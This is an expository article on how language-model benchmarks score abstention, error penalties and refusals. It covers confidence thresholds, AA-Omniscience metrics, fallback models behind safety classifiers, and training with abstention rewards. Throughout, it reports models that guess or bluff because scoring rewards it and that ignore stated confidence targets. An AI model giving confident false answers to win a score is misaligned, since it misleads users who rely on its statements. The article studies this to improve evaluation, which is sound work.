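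For one FreeCiv test, Lee and colleagues selected 750 questions whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 5% and 95%. All 24 models scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which gives an average error of about 0.07, compared with 0.103 for the best model. Lee and colleagues note that the even spread helps the constant forecast.

Such a selection can penalise good forecasts. Suppose 100 questions look identical to a forecaster. The event has a 2% chance of happening in 80 of them and a 50% chance in the other 20. The best forecast for every question is the average, 11.6%.

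| Questions scored | Average error of saying 11.6% | Average error of saying 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.037 | 0.184 |
| Only the 20 with a true probability of 50% | 0.147 | 0 |

An evaluator who keeps only the mid-range questions will conclude that the forecaster's probabilities are far too low and that an uninformative 50% is perfect. Reweighting the 20 questions can't change this, because 50% is exactly right for each of them. The evidence for the lower forecast was in the 80 questions the evaluator removed. Weighting can help only if the evaluator keeps some questions of every kind and knows what share of each kind was kept.

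The FreeCiv models' forecasts had a correlation of only 0.19 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.47 for a simple forecast based on how often similar events happened in other games. That simple forecast had an average error of 0.074 on the same selected questions, so selection doesn't explain all of the models' poor results.

The models' ranking also depends on the mix of questions. On FreeCiv questions with true probabilities of 5% or less, only the nine models that gave the lowest probabilities overall beat the simple forecast, and they scored worse on the mid-range questions because of those low probabilities. When Lee and colleagues combined all 1,100 selected yes/no questions with equal weights, nine of the 24 models beat a constant forecast of 50%, which had beaten every model on the mid-range set.

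An evaluator can avoid penalising good forecasts in this way by scoring a random sample of the candidate questions. Selecting questions by something the reporters can see also works. For instance, about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Removing them would change the average difficulty, but a forecaster who knew the price could take it into account, so an honest forecast on the remaining questions would still have the best expected score.

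## What reward makes "I don't know" the best answer at the right time?

Most language-model benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability q of being correct, answering earns q points on average and abstaining earns none. Answering is therefore better whenever q is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where a guess has one chance in 365. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that some answer always beats abstaining under this scoring, whatever the model believes. Some possible answer must be correct, so at least one has a positive chance of earning the point.

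"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, and a fair reply that contains factual errors should get 5 or 6.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a follow-up by the same four researchers, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

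| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Selective accuracy | Average score if a wrong answer costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% | −0.05 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% | −0.56 |

On plain accuracy, o4-mini ranks first, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer reverses the ranking.

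### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention earns 0. The expected reward for answering is

q × 1 − (1 − q) × λ = (1 + λ)q − λ.

This is above zero, the reward for abstaining, when

q > λ/(1 + λ).

| Error penalty λ | Confidence threshold | Expected reward for answering at q = 60% | Expected reward for answering at q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
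| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The penalty for a wrong answer has to grow quickly to push the confidence threshold for answering towards 100%. A 99% threshold needs a penalty of 99 points. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used prompts that threatened models with a loss of 100 points, which makes answering worthwhile only above 99.01% confidence.

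Rewarding abstention has the same effect as penalising errors. Kalai and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. Subtracting t from all three rewards and dividing by 1 − t turns them into 1, −t/(1 − t) and 0, so the confidence threshold for answering is t. They prefer this version because it is easier to explain. If abstaining gets 75% of the credit, answering is the better choice when the chance of being right is above 75%.

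A model that follows the threshold exactly, using accurate probabilities, will have a selective accuracy at least as high as the threshold, because every answer it gives is at least that likely to be correct. A model can also reach that accuracy without following the threshold. Suppose it answers every question, with a 95% chance of being right on half of them and a 60% chance on the other half. Its selective accuracy is 77.5%, which meets a target of 75%, but with the matching penalty of 3 it averages only 0.10 points per question, compared with 0.40 if it abstains on the harder half.

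### Chow's rule

The threshold is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) studied pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. For example, a machine that reads handwritten digits might pass an illegible one to a person. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarises Chow's approach, which assigns one penalty to a mistake and another to a rejection. The system should reject an input when the expected penalty for classifying it is higher than the penalty for rejecting it.

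If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and d for a rejection, the system should reject whenever its chance of being wrong, 1 − q, is above d. In the points scheme, abstaining earns 1 point less than a correct answer, and a mistake earns 1 + λ points less. The penalty for a rejection is therefore 1/(1 + λ) times the penalty for a mistake. Setting d to this value gives the same threshold, λ/(1 + λ). For example, if misreading a digit is four times as bad as asking a person, the machine should classify only the digits it is at least 75% sure of.

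Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Suppose that raising the threshold from 75% to 76% makes the machine reject another 100 digits. Each had a 75% to 76% chance of being right, so about 24 or 25 would have been mistakes. Adding up the mistakes from every such step above a threshold gives the total the machine makes at that threshold, without anyone checking its answers.

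Both the rule and this calculation depend on accurate probabilities. A system that is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time will answer when the penalty is 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer.

### Exams that subtract points

Some exams have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the American AMC mathematics contests, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. A traditional rule for questions with five options subtracts a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. This gives a threshold of 0.25/1.25 = 20%, which is the chance of guessing correctly at random. More generally, a penalty of 1/(k − 1) on a question with k options gives a threshold of 1/k.

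This rule removes the average gain from blind guessing, but an informed guess still scores higher on average than a blank. A student who can rule out one of the five options and guesses among the rest gains 0.06 points on average. Ruling out two raises the gain to 0.17, so a student who left 12 questions of this second kind blank would score two points lower on average than if they had guessed.

A student just above the pass mark might still reasonably omit questions. Guessing blindly on 20 questions has an expected score of zero, but luck typically moves the total by about 2.2 points, which could make the student fail.

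Ackerman's word-analogy experiment recorded the answers people withheld, and these show how the right decision depends on the penalty. With equal gains and losses, participants were right to withhold answers that had a 34% to 37% chance of being correct. On an exam with four options and a penalty of a third of a point, those same answers would have earned an average of 0.12 to 0.16 points each. People who kept the same standard would miss those points. They might answer more freely under the milder penalty, though Ackerman's participants adjusted too little when the rewards changed.

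### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling language models the scoring rule, as many exams tell students. The prompt in their 2025 preprint includes an instruction to answer only if confidence is above t, along with the scoring: a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. They call the goal *behavioural calibration*, meaning that the model answers when its chance of being correct is above t and abstains when it is below.

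The preprint contains an arithmetic slip. It pairs targets of 50%, 75% and 90% with penalties of 1, 2 and 9, but the penalty for 75% should be 0.75/0.25 = 3. With a penalty of 2, the threshold is only 67%. A model that was 70% sure would then lose an expected 0.1 points by obeying the instruction to abstain. The *Nature* paper uses the correct penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The preprint also reverses the rule at one point, describing the best behaviour as saying "I don't know" when the probability of being correct is *greater* than the target.)

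Researchers had penalised wrong answers before, but usually without stating the penalty in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues argue that when the penalty is unstated, no single model can be best at every penalty unless it is always correct, because the higher the penalty, the more often a model should abstain. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can adapt to each. They also want to add stated penalties to established benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because developers focus less on separate tests of hallucination (plausible but false statements).

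The instructions affected how the two OpenAI models compared. When prompted to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the original test therefore came from abstaining, not from worse recall of facts.

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The results for GPT-5 were:

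| Scoring | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, rule not stated | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Penalty of 1, rule not stated | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| No penalty, rule stated | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Penalty of 1, rule stated | 0.18 | 0.30 |

A developer who looks only at ordinary accuracy, in the first row, would reject the safeguard. When the rule was stated, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. The comparison is less direct at zero penalty, however, because there the safeguard chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

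### Do models adjust to the stated penalty?

The four models abstained more often as the target rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all of them had negative average scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

Other tests found even less adjustment. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models about penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. On difficult expert-level questions, the models still answered almost everything, even at the highest penalties. The researchers then applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence instead of using the models' own decisions. At penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, rescaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. Its stated confidence therefore contained useful information that it hadn't used in its decisions.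 But always abstaining would have scored zero, so the stated confidence was still too high.

A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is following the target either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). At a target of 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, raising the target made the models abstain slightly less.

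Moon also looked for questions that a model declined at one target but answered at a stricter one. A model whose confidence doesn't depend on the target should never do this, yet one version did on 40% of the questions. Evaluators therefore need to check which questions a model answers at each target, as well as how many.

### Objections to the proposal

People rarely state a confidence target when they ask a question, so a model could follow stated targets perfectly and still bluff in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that tests with unstated penalties could measure whether a model can distinguish serious mistakes from minor ones. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for instance, usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. But an evaluator would have to put a number on each harm, and developers could dispute those numbers. A stated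 target allows objective grading even if the evaluator picked it at random, although it doesn't test whether a model can choose a sensible threshold itself.

High penalties for wrong answers favour models that abstain. A benchmark that used only a penalty of 9 would rank a model that never answers above all four frontier models. Including questions with no penalty helps identify such a model, because it scores zero on them while the others earn points.

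Penalties for wrong answers also magnify grading mistakes. Many benchmarks use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues note that these sometimes accept wrong answers. Under plain accuracy, such a mistake adds one point to the total. With a nine-point penalty, it adds ten, because the model gains one point instead of losing nine. Evaluators who use high penalties therefore need more reliable graders.

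Many useful replies are neither full answers nor abstentions. If someone asks for a birthday, "sometime in autumn" may be more helpful than "I don't know" and less likely to be wrong than a precise date. Kalai and colleagues accept that grading answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves too few categories, but argue that it improves on grading them only as right or wrong. Their scheme could still discourage partial answers if graders counted them as wrong.

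### From one threshold to a proper scoring rule

When a model follows a target of 75%, its decision to answer shows that its confidence is above 75%, but not whether it is 76% or 99%. If an evaluator instead asks the model for its confidence and applies the threshold, reports of 76% and 99% lead to the same reward, so the scoring rule is proper but not strictly proper.

With several targets, such as 50%, 75% and 90%, the model's decisions to answer or abstain show which of four intervals contains its confidence. Averaging the reward over every target from 0% to 100% makes it depend on the model's exact confidence and produces a version of the Brier score.

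The penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 100%, so it helps to multiply all the rewards by 1 − t. A correct answer then earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention still earns 0. The scaling doesn't change the best decision at any target below 100%, because it multiplies every option's reward by the same positive number. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, use the same scaling to stop the largest penalties from dominating a model's training.

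Now suppose a model acts on a confidence of c. Write y = 1 if its answer is correct and y = 0 if it is wrong. The average reward follows in five steps:

1. The model answers at every target below c and abstains at every target above it. Only targets from 0 to c contribute to the average.
2. If the answer is correct, the contribution is the integral of 1 − t from 0 to c, which is c − c²/2.
3. If the answer is wrong, the contribution is the integral of −t from 0 to c, which is −c²/2.
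4. The expression yc − c²/2 covers both cases.
5. Since y is 0 or 1, y² = y, and so (y − c)² = y − 2yc + c². Rearranging gives

average reward = yc − c²/2 = ½[y − (y − c)²].

Here y is 1 for a correct answer, and (y − c)² is the Brier score of the model's confidence. The average reward is half the difference between correctness and the Brier score, (y − (y − c)²)/2. For example, a model that acts on a confidence of 80% earns 0.48 if it is right and −0.32 if it is wrong.

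To see that honesty is the only best policy, let q again be the true chance of being correct. The expected reward is

qc − c²/2 = ½q² − ½(q − c)²,

which is highest only when c = q. If q is 60%, acting on 60% earns 0.18 on average, while acting on either 30% or 90% earns 0.135. The best achievable reward, ½q², also rises with q, so the model does better by giving the answer most likely to be correct than by giving a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence.

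In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues use this averaging to train models to state their confidence. They turned to it after a model trained with targets in its prompts failed to respond to them. Their rewards are 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention. Each is twice the corresponding scaled reward above, plus 2t − 1. The extra term averages to zero over all targets, so their average reward is correctness minus the Brier score, exactly twice the result above.

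The average can weight some targets more than others. Moon notes that proper scoring rules in general are mixtures of threshold scores like these, and the weights determine which rule results. Wu and colleagues also try weights proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which emphasise targets near 0% and 100%. They cut off the extremes to keep the rewards finite. With these weights, the reward for a correct answer depends on the logarithm of c and the reward for a wrong one on the logarithm of 1 − c, as in the log score.

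The two rules treat confident mistakes so differently because they weight the targets differently. A model that raises its confidence in a wrong answer from 99% to 99.9% also answers at the targets between those values. With equal weights, those targets make up less than a hundredth of the average, and the extra loss is 0.009. With the other weights, it is 2.3 before Wu and colleagues rescale the total.

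## How can language models be compared when they may decline to answer?

When a model is allowed to decline, a benchmark produces three counts: correct answers (c), wrong answers (w) and declined questions (d). Evaluators combine these counts in different ways, and two models can swap places depending on the formula. Four common measures, for N questions in total, are:

- accuracy = c/N
- selective accuracy = c/(c + w)
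- hallucination rate = w/(w + d)
- net score = 100 × (c − w)/N

The last two come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

Suppose two models each receive 100 questions. Model A gets 80 right and 14 wrong, and declines 6. Model B gets 5 right and none wrong, and declines 95.

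| Measure | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 5% | A |
| Selective accuracy | 85% | 100% | B |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 70% | 0% | B |
| Net score | 66 | 5 | A |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 9 points | −46 | 5 | B |

The net score is the points scheme from the previous section with a penalty of 1, so it favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% sure. The two models tie when the penalty is 75/14 (about 5.4) points. Someone who checks every answer before using it would be much better off with A. Someone who acts on the answers without checking them should prefer B if one mistake cancels out nine correct answers, although B will rarely help.

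A's existing answers would score −46. If A had been given the nine-point penalty in advance, it might have withheld some of them. Applying a new penalty to old answers therefore scores those answers fairly, but it doesn't measure how well the model can adapt to the penalty.

### Why knowing more can raise the hallucination rate

Only 14 of A's 94 answers, or 15%, are wrong, yet its hallucination rate is 70%. The rate is high because A answers so many questions correctly that only 20 remain in the denominator.

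If A learned the answers to five of the six questions it had declined, it would have 85 right, 14 wrong and 1 declined. Its hallucination rate would rise from 70% to 93%, even though its mistakes would be the same. The rate is a sensible measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacks the right one, but it is a poor way to compare models with very different amounts of knowledge.

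Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5% in the company's widely quoted overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. Model A therefore earns 8 + 1.5 = 9.5 of the 15 available points. A model that declined every question would earn 5.

If A instead correctly answered one of the questions it declined, its accuracy would be worth 8.1 points, but its hallucination rate would rise to 14/19. The other component would fall to 1.3 and the total to 9.4, so A would lose points for giving a correct answer. The net score doesn't have this fault, because replacing a declined answer with a correct one always adds the same amount.

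### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question had a short, exact answer. Models answered from memory, without web search or other tools. They were instructed to be clear if they didn't know the answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The instructions did not mention a penalty or a confidence threshold, so each model had to set its own threshold for answering.

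A second language model grades the answers, using a fourth category for partly correct ones. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and a reply of "25" is graded partly correct. Partly correct answers don't change the net score, but they count in the hallucination rate's denominator, along with wrong answers and declined questions.

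The grader also has to decide what counts as declining. In one example from its instructions, a model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the grader must mark the question as not attempted. A model can therefore offer a hedged guess without risking a point.

At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 and answered 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions and had a net score of about −10.

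Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model refusing every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. They suggest that a future version could subtract only half a point for a wrong answer, which would lower the confidence threshold from 50% to 33%. The ranking still makes sense if a mistake does as much harm as a correct answer does good, because a model that is wrong more often than it is right is then worse than no model. The net score measures this balance of good and harm, so a reader who wants to know how much a model knows also needs its accuracy.

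### The current results

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the questions with a set of 3,000, dropping those that had become too easy and those it had published. Scores on the two versions are not comparable. On the current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

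Since the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.2 must have answered about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrongly. The remaining 9% were declined or partly correct. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, so it closely resembles the invented model A.

Gemini 4 Carbon is more cautious, but it does not match model B. Fable 5.2, at different settings, holds the top three places on net score, so Carbon's net score is at most 64. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, Carbon got at most about 66% of the questions right. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2's answers would earn about −29, and Carbon would score higher even if it had answered only a fifth of the questions correctly.

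An earlier 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, used the original questions and had a different leader on each measure. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (67%), GPT-6 Astra the highest net score (44), and MiniCPM5-1B the lowest hallucination rate (1%). MiniCPM5-1B, from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, has one billion parameters and is small enough to run on a phone.

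Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that MiniCPM5-1B had a net score of −1 and declined "the vast majority" of the questions. Allowing for rounding, the two published numbers imply that the model got less than 1% of the questions right and at most 1.5% wrong, so it declined, or answered partly correctly, more than 97%.

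A user asked on the download page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* whether the model's first place was a mistake. The reply, apparently from the developers, said that a small model can get this result by refusing often, and that the rate has to be read together with accuracy and how often the model answers. OpenBMB had left the result out of its description of the model for that reason.

Declining is still better than what other models of this size do. Artificial Analysis reports that they typically attempt a large share of the questions and get net scores between −70 and −89. Anyone who used one of them as a reference work would read mostly false statements.

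The larger MiniCPM5-2B, which Artificial Analysis (2026) tested in September, declined less often. It attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% right, for a net score of −12. Qwen3.5 9B, a model about four times its size, got 16% right but scored −53. Qwen's accuracy is twice as high, but any penalty above about 0.16 points per wrong answer puts MiniCPM5-2B ahead. Only about 29% of MiniCPM5-2B's answers were correct, so at a penalty of 1 it would have scored higher by declining every question.

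### Reading a change between two versions

When Claude Fable 5.1 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared it with its predecessor, Fable 5. Accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 67.2%, but so had the hallucination rate, from 63.6% to 72.6%. The net scores were level.

| Per 100 questions | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Wrong | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| Declined or partly correct | 12.6 | 9.0 |
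| Net score | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −0.6 | −4.2 |

(The rows below "Correct" follow from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.)

The nine-point rise in the hallucination rate corresponds to fewer than two extra wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.1 gained one correct answer for each extra wrong one, which leaves the net score unchanged when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. A user who would penalize wrong answers more heavily has a reason to prefer the older model, which the net score alone would not show.

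### Hard questions make models look overconfident

Artificial Analysis tries its questions on leading models and removes the questions that are too easy. This keeps the test useful for ranking strong models, but it also affects what the hallucination rate means. Suppose a model is 90% sure of each of its answers to 100 questions and gets 90 right, so its confidence is accurate. If the evaluator removes 60 questions that every model answered correctly, the model is right on 30 of the remaining 40, so it now seems to be right only 75% of the time when it is 90% sure.

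As with the FreeCiv questions, the evaluator's selection makes accurate probabilities look wrong. Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their classification of models as more or less reliable holds for questions of a different difficulty. A hallucination rate of 57% on this test is therefore weak evidence of how often Fable 5.2 would bluff on everyday questions.

### SimpleQA's combined score

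SimpleQA, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, came with a different way to combine the counts. Its F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and selective accuracy, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. In terms of the counts,

F = 2c/(N + c + w).

Model B has perfect selective accuracy, but it answers so few questions that its F-score is only 0.10, compared with 0.82 for model A. A model therefore can't win on F-score by declining nearly every question.

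It is less effective against guessing. If a model answers one more question instead of declining it, with a chance q of being right, the top of the fraction grows by 2q on average and the bottom by 1. The score improves if 2q is larger than F, so the model gains by guessing whenever

q > F/2.

The F-score is never above 1, so a model that is more than 50% sure should always answer. The confidence threshold for answering is lowest for the weakest models. A model with an F-score of 0.3 raises its score by guessing whenever it is more than 15% sure.

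In an earlier set of SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% of questions right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. Their F-scores are 0.30 and 0.24, so the F-score, unlike accuracy, ranks the more cautious model first. But if GPT-5-thinking-mini also answered the 52% of questions it had declined and got a fifth of them right, its F-score would rise to 0.32, even though the share of questions it got wrong would rise from 26% to 68%.

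Wei and colleagues also suggested the points scheme with a fixed penalty, which gives every model the same threshold. Jackson and colleagues based AA-Omniscience's net score on that suggestion.

Other benchmarks report the numbers separately. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* describes a test that lists accuracy on attempted questions beside overall accuracy. GPT-5 answered 64.3% of the questions it attempted correctly, and 55.7% of all questions. Dividing 55.7 by 64.3 shows that it attempted about 87% of the questions, so readers can work out the shares it got right, got wrong and declined to answer.

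### Curves of error against coverage

All of these measures describe a model at the point where it happened to stop answering. If the evaluator also has a confidence for every answer, including those the model would have withheld, they can work out the error rate at other stopping points. They sort the answers from most to least confident and calculate the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20%, and so on up to 100%. Plotting these error rates against coverage gives what is often called a risk–coverage curve.

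Two more invented models, C and D, each answer ten questions. When each model's answers are ranked from most to least confident, C's only mistake is ranked second, and D's four mistakes are ranked fifth, sixth, eighth and tenth.

| Coverage | Error rate of C | Error rate of D |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 60% | 17% | 33% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 40% |

Researchers often summarise such a curve by the area under it, which is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so a lower area is better. The area is 0.193 for both C and D, but the better choice depends on how many questions the user needs answered. Someone who needs an answer to every question should choose C, which makes a quarter as many mistakes as D. If a human expert can take 60% of the questions, D is the better choice because it answers the rest correctly.

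The area also gives heavy weight to the few most confident answers. With ten questions, a mistake on the most confident answer adds 0.29 to the area, while one on the least confident adds 0.01. This weighting may suit an application that uses only the most confident answers, but in one that answers nearly every question, the two mistakes do similar harm.

The curve also doesn't show whether a model stops answering at the right point. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. A model can rank its answers very well and still give far too many, as GPT-5-mini did when Wang and colleagues raised the penalties. Evaluators who publish a curve should therefore mark where the model stops answering on its own.

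### Refusals made for safety reasons

Some models decline questions that they could answer. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate programs that screen each prompt for dangerous subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. According to the article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps, while developers who used the programming interface got a refusal unless they switched on the same fallback.

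A refusal like this depends on the topic, not on the model's chance of being right, so it can't be used to judge how well the model predicts its own errors. But AA-Omniscience's grading instructions put refusals in the same category as "I don't know". Suppose a safety filter blocked a random tenth of model A's questions. A would then have 72 right, 12.6 wrong and 15.4 declined. Its net score would fall from 66 to 59, but its hallucination rate would also fall, from 70% to 45%, which would look like an improvement even though the model hadn't changed.

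When Fable 5 refused a question, Artificial Analysis counted the fallback model's answer instead. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered about 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index and 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). As many as nine of Fable 5's 65 percentage points of accuracy could therefore come from Opus 4.8. The current figures for Fable 5.2 also include fallback answers.

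Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The choice made little difference to Fable 5's score on the overall index, which was 75.14% with the fallback's answers and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

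The gap between those two GPQA scores consists of refused questions that the fallback model got right. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 38% of the questions, so Fable 5 got at least 89% of the others right. Neither of Vals AI's scores is enough to show this alone, because the higher one doesn't show the refusals and the lower one makes an excellent science model look poor.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, took a third approach and compared models on only the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without help. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. With the diverted tasks included, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. Using the same tasks for every model makes the comparison fair, but only for the subjects that the classifiers let through.

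The right score depends on what the reader needs to know. A customer of Anthropic's apps gets answers from a combination of two models, so the blended score fits. A biologist who uses the programming interface with the fallback off needs a score that counts refusals. A researcher who wants to know what Fable 5 itself can do needs the results on the tasks it handled alone, though these leave out the subjects where its abilities cause the most concern.

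### What a fair report must show

A fair report starts with the counts of correct, partly correct, wrong and declined answers, because readers can calculate every measure from them except the curve. It includes the exact instructions, since a model that was told the penalty faced a different task from one that was not. It also lists blocked questions separately from "I don't know" answers, and the fallback model's answers separately from the main model's.

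Reports should give scores at several penalties for wrong answers, such as 0, 1, 3 and 9, so that readers can use the ranking that fits their needs. Each set of scores should include a model that declines every question, which always scores 0. The scores also need margins of error, which grow with the penalty. With 3,000 questions, the random choice of questions typically shifts a result like Fable 5.2's by about 1.2 points at a penalty of 1 and about 6 points at a penalty of 9.

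Artificial Analysis also published the share of questions Fable 5.1 attempted, 93.4%, so readers can work out most of the counts. Per 100 questions, the model got 67.2 right, 2.4 partly right and 23.8 wrong, and declined 6.6. Readers can't work out how many of the 67.2 correct answers came from another model.

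## What happens when models are trained on abstention rewards?

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and "I don't know" earns 0, a model scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). The model can learn this rule only indirectly, through many small adjustments based on the rewards for the replies it generates. Some models trained this way have learned to decline mostly the questions they would have got wrong. Others have behaved the same regardless of the size of the penalty, or have stopped answering altogether.

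### Learning from groups of replies

Most of the experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close relative. For each question, the model generates a group of replies, and a program or another language model grades them. GRPO then gives each reply an advantage:

advantage = (reply's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Replies with a positive advantage become more likely, and replies with a negative one become less likely.

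Suppose λ is 1, so a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and an abstention earns 0. If a group of eight replies contains two correct answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions, the average reward is −0.125. The abstentions are slightly above average, so they become more likely. With five correct answers, one wrong one and two abstentions, the average is 0.5 and abstaining becomes less likely. Training therefore encourages abstention on the hard question and discourages it on the easy one, even though it earns the same reward on both.

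If every reply in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A model therefore can't learn from these rewards to start saying "I don't know" if it never does, or to stop if it always does.

Training usually also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ). Developers rely on this penalty to prevent drastic changes in behaviour.

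### Successes with a penalty of 1

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO and a penalty of 1. (This is Zhepei Wei, not the Jason Wei behind SimpleQA.) The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's test questions, when it also received retrieved documents:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Selective accuracy |
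|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Trained with abstentions scored as wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Trained with a penalty of 1 and abstentions at 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

A model trained with abstentions scored as wrong almost never abstained. Compared with that model, the one trained to abstain gave about 20 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and lost fewer than four correct ones. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, it declined to answer 84.5% and got the rest wrong.

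Abstention reduced correct answers more when the models had to answer from memory. Averaged over four test sets, Qwen 2.5 7B's correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 give confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The trained models declined 15%, 24% and 34% of the questions, so they correctly abstained more often at higher thresholds.

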